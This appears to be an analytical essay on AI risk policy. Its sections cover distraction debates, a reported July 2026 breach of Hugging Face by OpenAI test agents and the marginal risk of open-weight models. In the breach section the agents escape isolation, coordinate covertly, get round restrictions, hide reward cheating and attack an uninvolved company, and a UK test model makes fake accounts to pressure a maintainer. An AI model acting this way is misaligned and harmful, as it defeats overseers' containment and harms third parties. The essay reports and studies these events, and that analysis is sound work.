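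### Legislators' time and research budgets

The stronger version of the critics' argument is that warnings of catastrophe distract institutions. A parliament has a fixed number of sitting days and a research council has a fixed budget, and a few dozen people may decide how to use them. Every voter could remain worried about biased hiring software while ministers spent the year on bioweapons, and no survey of the public could detect the ministers' change of focus. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

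The record of 2023, when the warnings were loudest, gives some evidence that they did not distract policymakers from present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI came five months after the extinction statement and covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI and had warned that talk of extinction diverts resources, called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee in Britain said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, though it would not rule catastrophe out. The committee shared the critics' concern, so it was probably not among the most distracted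 legislators.

The best example supporting the claim that these warnings distract is the UK government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers replied that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. That division is reasonable if present harms get comparable effort elsewhere, but a meeting of heads of government takes up the kind of scarce attention the critics had in mind.

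Funders also continued to support the critics. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, raising the annual average from about $114,000 to $443,000. Its grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by Mitchell's former colleague Timnit Gebru, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, but did not say over what period.

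Public interest shows a similar pattern. Several prominent critics, including Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker, gained Twitter followers faster during and after the spring of 2023 than before. In Google search data from January 2022 onwards, after controlling for general interest in AI, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The fall in copyright searches could be a sign of distraction, since consent is one of the harms that Luccioni and her colleagues stress, but people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI.

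None of this is strong evidence. Something other than existential risk could have caused the change in searches. Foundations take months to decide on grants, so awards made in 2023 may reflect earlier priorities. Above all, nobody knows how much attention present harms would have received without the extinction statement, and it might have been more. Still, the record does count against the idea that the warnings caused attention or money for present harms to collapse in 2023.

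The argument about distraction is partly about the size of the risk. People who disagree about the chance of extinction will disagree about what counts as a distraction, even if they agree on how time and money were spent.

### Two meanings of "hypothetical"

A danger can be hypothetical because nobody has observed it, or because nobody has evidence for it. Nobody could observe human extinction and then discuss it, so the useful question is whether there is evidence for the steps that might lead to it. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), a critical examination of recent predictions of doom, identifies three steps in the classic argument: an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI; then superintelligence; then lethal misalignment, in which a superintelligent system pursues aims that kill people.

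Some claims about present harms are also hypothetical, such as the claim that biased pictures affect who gets hired. And part of the argument about catastrophe is no longer conjecture, because it was observed in a July 2026 event that harmed Hugging Face.

### The breach of July 2026

According to OpenAI (2026), the company was running an internal test of its models' hacking ability. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. To measure the most they could do, OpenAI had weakened their tendency to refuse hacking tasks. It ran them in an isolated environment without direct internet access. The models escaped to the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them.

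Alarms went off at Hugging Face on Saturday 11 July, and the intruders moved through several internal systems over the weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the discovery to software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. Staff stopped the intrusion, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the attack to the police without knowing whose agents were responsible. They also changed the alert system so that serious alarms reach someone within minutes on any day, which suggests that the first weekend alarms did not. OpenAI's security team had noticed unusual activity on its side, but Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reported that for several days the company's employees did not know what their models were doing. OpenAI said publicly on 21 July that the models were its own.

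The damage was small. The intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models or datasets on its platform. OpenAI later found that its models had also entered four accounts on four other online services during the incident. The models used two of the accounts to support the attack and only read the contents of the other two.

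Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on site at OpenAI. They described agents that were supposed to be isolated but found a way to coordinate, which let them do things none could have done alone, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* (2026).

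In *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work*, Fernández-Macías (2026) traces the behaviour to May, when agents in training had already found ways to communicate and get round their restrictions, and training rewarded them for it. OpenAI wiped the communication channels before the hacking test, but the agents started coordinating again. Fernández-Macías gives a stranger motive than OpenAI's first account did: the agents attacked the platform to hide their cheating from a scorer that did not exist. An inspector who followed Mitchell's 2024 advice and read only the training texts would probably have missed this behaviour, because the agents learned it from the tasks and rewards.

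A second, smaller case occurred the same month. In a UK AI Security Institute test with internet access on and hacking safeguards off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

### What the breach is evidence for

The July breach was a loss of control on a small scale. Sceptics have offered two main reasons for making less of it.

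Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that OpenAI had not restricted the agents properly, that they followed a logical path to an outside server, and that alarmed commentators accepted the industry's story about how powerful its products are. Security researchers quoted by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack*, called the attack noisy, old-school and stoppable. These are good reasons not to treat the agents as unstoppable, but they offer little reassurance. A company with every incentive to contain its most capable models wrongly thought it had done so, and better agents will not need a brilliant attack if an old-school one was enough to get into a platform used by millions.

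Fernández-Macías argues that the agents had no goals of their own and broke out to carry out an assigned task more perfectly. He calls this obedience rather than rebellion, and concludes that responsibility stays with the people who set the goals. He is right about responsibility, but few serious arguments about loss of control depend on rebellion. They usually concern a system that pursues its assigned goal by means its makers never wanted, which is what happened in July.

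Barry (2026) wrote in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that expert assessments and tests of hacking skill had already led Epoch AI to expect that leading models could carry out an attack like this breach. Measurements of current systems therefore gave a useful warning before the event. That supports Mitchell's case for step-by-step testing and weakens any argument that policy must wait for observed damage. However, the tests measured ability and did not show whether agents would use it against a real company that nobody had told them to attack.

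Extinction is a much larger claim, and a simple calculation shows how much the breach bears on it. Suppose that in June 2026 someone put the chance that developers cannot reliably contain their most capable agents at 20%. Suppose also that a breach like July's has an 80% chance of happening in a given year if they can't, and a 10% chance if they can. After the breach, that person's estimate should rise from 20% to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08), or about 67%. These inputs are illustrative, but most reasonable ones would produce a large rise.

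If extinction would require a loss of control first, its probability rises by the same factor, a little over three. But the starting probability depends on how often losses of control would end in extinction, and the breach provides almost no evidence about that. Someone who expects extinction and someone who expects decades of expensive, survivable accidents would both have predicted something like the July 2026 breach. The agents had a narrow task, ordinary security staff stopped them, and OpenAI deactivated the prototype afterwards. Nothing in the case shows that a system could take and keep control of anything essential to people.

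### The company's response

Mitchell and Jernite appear to have made no public comment on the breach, and it is unclear whether Luccioni, who has left Hugging Face, has made one. The company's reaction is not necessarily theirs. The 2025 paper on autonomous agents by Mitchell, Luccioni and colleagues does fit the case well, since it warned that the risk to people grows as they hand more control to the machine.

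That reaction came from Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, who wrote about the attack in the *Financial Times* on 10 September 2026. Bao Yilong summarised the article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn in *被OpenAI的AI攻破之后，Hugging Face创始人刊文*. Wolf described three defences developers rely on: isolating a model, monitoring it, and aligning it, which here means training it to refuse to do harm. When the first two failed, so did the third, and the models never treated deception or breaking in as unacceptable. Wolf compared strengthening the outer defences without fixing this problem to building around a rotten core. He found the fake accounts in the British test more worrying than the attack on his own company, and noted that Anthropic and Meta had since reported other models escaping from isolated environments.

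Wolf's diagnosis needs qualifying because OpenAI had deliberately weakened its models' refusals for the test, which makes their behavior an imperfect guide to how its commercial products behave. But being allowed to hack inside the test does not explain why the agents attacked an uninvolved company outside it.

Wolf proposed that developers share their safety and alignment research openly, so that each can learn from the others' mistakes, and that the field build open-weight models for defence and put them into wide use before the next attack. He also announced an Open Alignment team at Hugging Face to work on the safety of open models, including their security, and said the field needed a hundred times more transparency and research investment. His two proposals suit a company whose business is distributing open models, which is a reason to examine them closely but not to dismiss them. The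 second proposal depends on whether open models help defenders more than attackers.

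## Whether open models add to the risk of misuse

Wolf's call for open-weight models in defence continues an argument that Jernite backed in October 2023 by signing Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. More than 1,800 people signed, including Yann LeCun of Meta and Joy Buolamwini. They accepted that malicious people can abuse open models, but said the same is true of proprietary ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They called the idea that only tight, proprietary control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

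The usual precedent for open models is open-source software, where outsiders find a flaw, somebody writes a fix, and users install it. Outsiders can find faults in open models too, and Luccioni and her colleagues needed access to the models to measure their energy use. But someone who downloaded a model to misuse it has no reason to install a safer version.

### Six steps for marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which has Jernite among its 25 authors, gives a way to check the general claim. Its framework assesses marginal risk, meaning the risk open models add beyond what people could already do without them. For example, an open language model can give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but people can already find such information online.

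The table lists their six steps and summarises the two cases they worked through: automated searches for software flaws, and sexual deepfakes (a form of non-consensual intimate imagery).

| Step | Searching for software flaws | Sexual deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, look for a way into a system | Individuals or online groups alter pictures of celebrities or people they know |
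| 2. Existing risk | Attackers have long had automated tools, and one flaw is enough | Photoshop and face-swapping came earlier, and one Telegram bot produced over 100,000 images of women |
| 3. Existing defences | Organisations layer their security and pay outsiders to report flaws | Social media platforms can take images down |
| 4. Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers using open models this way | Open models produce vast numbers of images, and non-experts can target a specific person |
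| 5. Ease of new defences | Defenders can search their own code with the same tools | Nobody can stop the spread of the general models, but platforms can remove versions made for abuse |
| 6. Assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing the models already released |

Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk low for software flaws and considerable for sexual deepfakes. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. One of these was by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, who had warned in 2023 that open models could help people spread disinformation, write targeted phishing emails and attack critical infrastructure. They described the threat of cyberattacks but gave no evidence that open models would add to it. Kapoor and colleagues noted that an incomplete study is not necessarily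 wrong.

The difficulty with this approach is that evidence of added risk often arrives only after a release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the model. A government that insists on such evidence will sometimes get it too late, but a government that acts without it may block useful models. The framework doesn't resolve this tradeoff, because it doesn't weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers that nobody has thought of. It also doesn't cover loss of control, since a footnote excludes "speculative AI takeover scenarios".

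### What a hosted service can prevent

In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for comments on open-weight models. Hugging Face's submission lists no authors, so its claims are the company's and not necessarily Jernite's. Hugging Face argued that open models can be riskier than hosted ones when three additional conditions hold. The misuse must need fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) that the hosted service doesn't offer. Malicious content must be easy for software to recognise. The hosted service's safeguards must also withstand basic evasion, such as "jailbreaking", in which a user words a request to get around the model's rules.

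The last two conditions make sense, because a service can't block what it fails to recognise or what users can easily disguise. A made-up example shows how much these conditions matter. Suppose 1,000 people want to use AI in an attack, and they try a hosted service first and turn to an open model if the service stops them. They succeed 10% of the time with the hosted model and 5% of the time with the weaker open one.

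If the service stops 100 of them, the other 900 carry out 90 successful attacks and the open model adds 5, an increase of about 6%. If the service stops 600, the other 400 carry out 40 successful attacks and the open model adds 30, an increase of 75%. So an open model's marginal risk grows as hosted services get better at refusing, even if the open model doesn't change.

The condition about fine-tuning looks too strict. In the example, the people the service turned away gain from an open model that does what they ask, even if they don't fine-tune it. If the model refuses, they can fine-tune the refusals away, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge.

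The three conditions also don't cover what happens after someone discovers a problem. A company can change its hosted service for every user at once. Elsewhere in the submission, Hugging Face argued that a company may be reluctant to withdraw a model built into a popular product, whereas a platform can add warnings, restrict downloads or remove a model. That argument is fair, but it doesn't apply to copies people have already downloaded.

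Developers can make an open model harder to misuse by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. For this reason, the BigCode project removed known malware from the training data for StarCoder 2, one of its later models. An attacker would then have to collect malicious examples and train the model on them, which takes more work than removing a refusal. This approach is close to the control over data that Mitchell recommends, and it has the same limits.

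### Who can run an open model

Jernite returned to the subject as a co-author of *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), which argues that policymakers pay too much attention to whether a developer has released a model and too little to who can actually use it. That depends on the cost of the hardware, the skill required and how useful the model is for a given purpose. Another co-author, from the other side of the argument about extinction, was Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 extinction statement. *Beyond Release* warns that being an author does not mean endorsing every point.

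Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was free to download, but anyone running it on their own machines needed at least eight high-end Nvidia chips, costing about $200,000. An unskilled criminal may find a closed model with a simple chat window much easier to use. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that open and closed release may both fail to deal fully with misuse.

Cost is a weaker barrier than the price of those chips suggests, because people can rent the chips by the hour and developers also make smaller versions of their models. Cost is hardly a barrier to generating images, since many image generators could run on an iPhone or a MacBook, as Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024.

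### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

The low rating for software flaws is out of date. Lawfare described an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released one to two months after the closed models it was compared with, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Kimi was competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at finding and exploiting flaws. According to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, the UK AI Security Institute has warned that open models could soon match the hacking ability of closed ones such as Anthropic's Mythos. In July 2026 Perrigo wrote that the overall gap between open and closed models is usually estimated at three to six months.

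In a 2025 assessment, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected capable open models to make it easier to build AI tools for both attack and defence. On 24 November 2026, it reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. The agency largely blamed widely available hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers sell illicit access to hosted models. One of the frameworks, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

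Hugging Face's three conditions would not have identified this danger. The frameworks are general tools, originally designed to test an organisation's own defences, so an attacker may not need to fine-tune anything. A service's operator can recognise an attack command but not always the intention behind it, since security staff use the same commands. The trade in resold access also shows that some attackers get round a hosted service's controls. By the company's test, open models should be no more dangerous than hosted ones here, yet attackers are using them. Price probably explains some of this, because attackers can run a free model as often as they like, even if many attempts fail.

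The NCSC did not say how many of the attacks used open models, so its report doesn't show how much these models added to the risk. It found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The frameworks are also easy to detect, at least for now. But the agency's David Chismon has warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, which undermines the assumption behind the 2024 rating.

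A gap of a few months between closed and open models still has some value. If a closed model can find a serious flaw in March and an open one can find it in July, defenders have four months to fix it. They can use that time only if the companies that develop closed models let them use those models for security work.

The evidence on biological weapons is thinner. Kapoor and colleagues cited two 2024 studies in which language models did not significantly increase people's access to the information needed for an attack, compared with the internet alone. They added that information might not be the main obstacle. But models have improved greatly since then, so those results are a poor guide to what a model can contribute in late 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears both biological attacks and cyberattacks because he thinks the attacker has a built-in advantage. The irreversible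 release of an open model is most worrying for biological weapons, because a single successful attack could kill a very large number of people.

### Sexual deepfakes

Hugging Face's submission calls non-consensual intimate imagery the most serious and pressing risk of new models, and says that openness affects it more than it affects other harms. This harm fits two of the three conditions well. An abuser can fine-tune an open image model on photographs of a particular victim, whereas a hosted service can refuse to offer this. Software can usually recognise nudity, though not whether the person in a picture consented, so a service can block sexual images of real people without losing much legitimate use. The harm fits the condition about evasion less well, since the submission cites the fake nude pictures of Taylor Swift as a case in which people got round content moderation.

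Hugging Face nevertheless defended openness on this point too. It argued that access to training data lets outsiders find the material that contributes most to the problem, so that developers can remove it. It also argued that the most worrying models are small enough for an organisation with moderate resources to train from scratch. However, better data will help only with future models, not with those people have already downloaded. The typical abuser is also an individual with a grudge and only a laptop, who couldn't train an image model from scratch but can easily download one that somebody else has adapted.

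Platforms that host such models therefore matter a great deal. Hugging Face likens models built for harassment or intimate imagery to malware and moderates them under its content policy. It has acted against GPT-4chan, a model whose training made it unusually likely to produce harassing text, and against models trained to reproduce someone's voice or likeness without consent. It also requires documentation for any model or dataset with more than 10,000 downloads.

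These are sensible rules, but the submission contains no figures on how many models the company removed, how long they had been available or how many people had downloaded them. Luccioni criticises AI companies for withholding comparable figures about energy. The same standard should apply to her former employer, particularly for a harm that it ranks first. A platform also judges the model rather than how people use it, so it may miss a general image model that people mostly use for abuse.

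The 2023 US executive order on AI singled out models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold far above the computation used to train deepfake models. Hugging Face asked for policy aimed at particular uses instead. The European Union's ban on "nudification" apps, which began to apply in December 2026, takes that approach. The ban should be easier to enforce against a business that sells fake nudes than against someone who makes them at home with a downloaded model.

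Sexual deepfakes bring the three researchers' concern for measurable harm into conflict with their defence of openness. The deepfakes have identifiable victims who did not consent, and open image models have made the abuse easier. Banning open image models now would do little for those victims, because existing copies would survive, and it would take useful tools from researchers and artists. But the harm is a good reason to check the next image model before release, and to remove versions made to depict real people without their consent. Kapoor and colleagues thought a crackdown on models tailored for this abuse was feasible and warranted.

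### The investigation of the July 2026 breach

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, they left a log of more than 17,000 events. The company's security team first tried to analyse it with leading commercial models, but the services refused because the log was full of real attack commands. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face reported that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that the stolen credentials recorded in the log never left its systems.

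Fortune (2026) and Perrigo both wrote that Hugging Face had used the open model GLM-5.2 to detect the attack, but the company's own account describes it only as a tool for the later analysis. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

On 24 July 2026, Hugging Face signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) with Nvidia, Meta and others, calling for the US government to avoid premature restrictions on open models. The signatories conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Three days later, a coalition led by Nvidia announced that it would build open tools for defence.

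People who worry about catastrophe saw the breach as a warning of what open models might do within months, once they caught up. Amodei, whose company did not sign the letter, said he had never supported a ban on open weights. He wanted governments to test every model above a certain level of ability before release, whether open or closed. That goes further than the NTIA, which in 2024 advised against restricting open weights but kept the option to do so if specific risks justified it.

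The breach doesn't clearly favour either side. The attacking models were closed, so keeping their weights private did not prevent the attack. However, OpenAI could switch its prototype off afterwards, which no developer can do to a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The commercial services' refusals are also evidence against the claim that open models add little risk, because they show that hosted safeguards stop some attack material. They don't show how much the safeguards would stop if a criminal disguised the requests, which Hugging Face's staff presumably made no effort to do.

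The refusals may also be easier to fix than the letter's signatories implied. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* argues that the services could analyse the log but couldn't check who was asking. If a security team could prove its identity and show that the log came from its own machines, a company could make a narrow exception. OpenMined is a nonprofit that develops technology for this kind of verification, so it is promoting its own work, but the argument is good. Verification would not help a defender who doesn't want to send stolen passwords to an outside company, and a model on the defender's own machines is hard to replace in that case.

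### Who gains from openness

Restrictions on open weights would hurt Hugging Face directly. Its prospective owner, Nvidia, benefits when many companies train and run models, because each needs chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, none of the letter's first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. OpenAI and Google, which do sell such access, signed later, and more than 270 organisations had joined by 3 August.

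The critics of openness have interests too. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) argues that free models threaten the enormous valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that academics like himself support open models because their research depends on them. He is a professor at Cornell who also works for Google DeepMind. These interests are a reason to ask for evidence from people with less at stake, but the NCSC's report deserves attention regardless of who profits from it.

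Artzi also points out that a closed model has an owner whom a victim can hold responsible. After the breach, Hugging Face proposed a settlement under which OpenAI would give $100 million, apparently to benefit users of Hugging Face's platform. If anonymous attackers had used an open-weight model instead, Hugging Face might have had no one to seek a settlement from.
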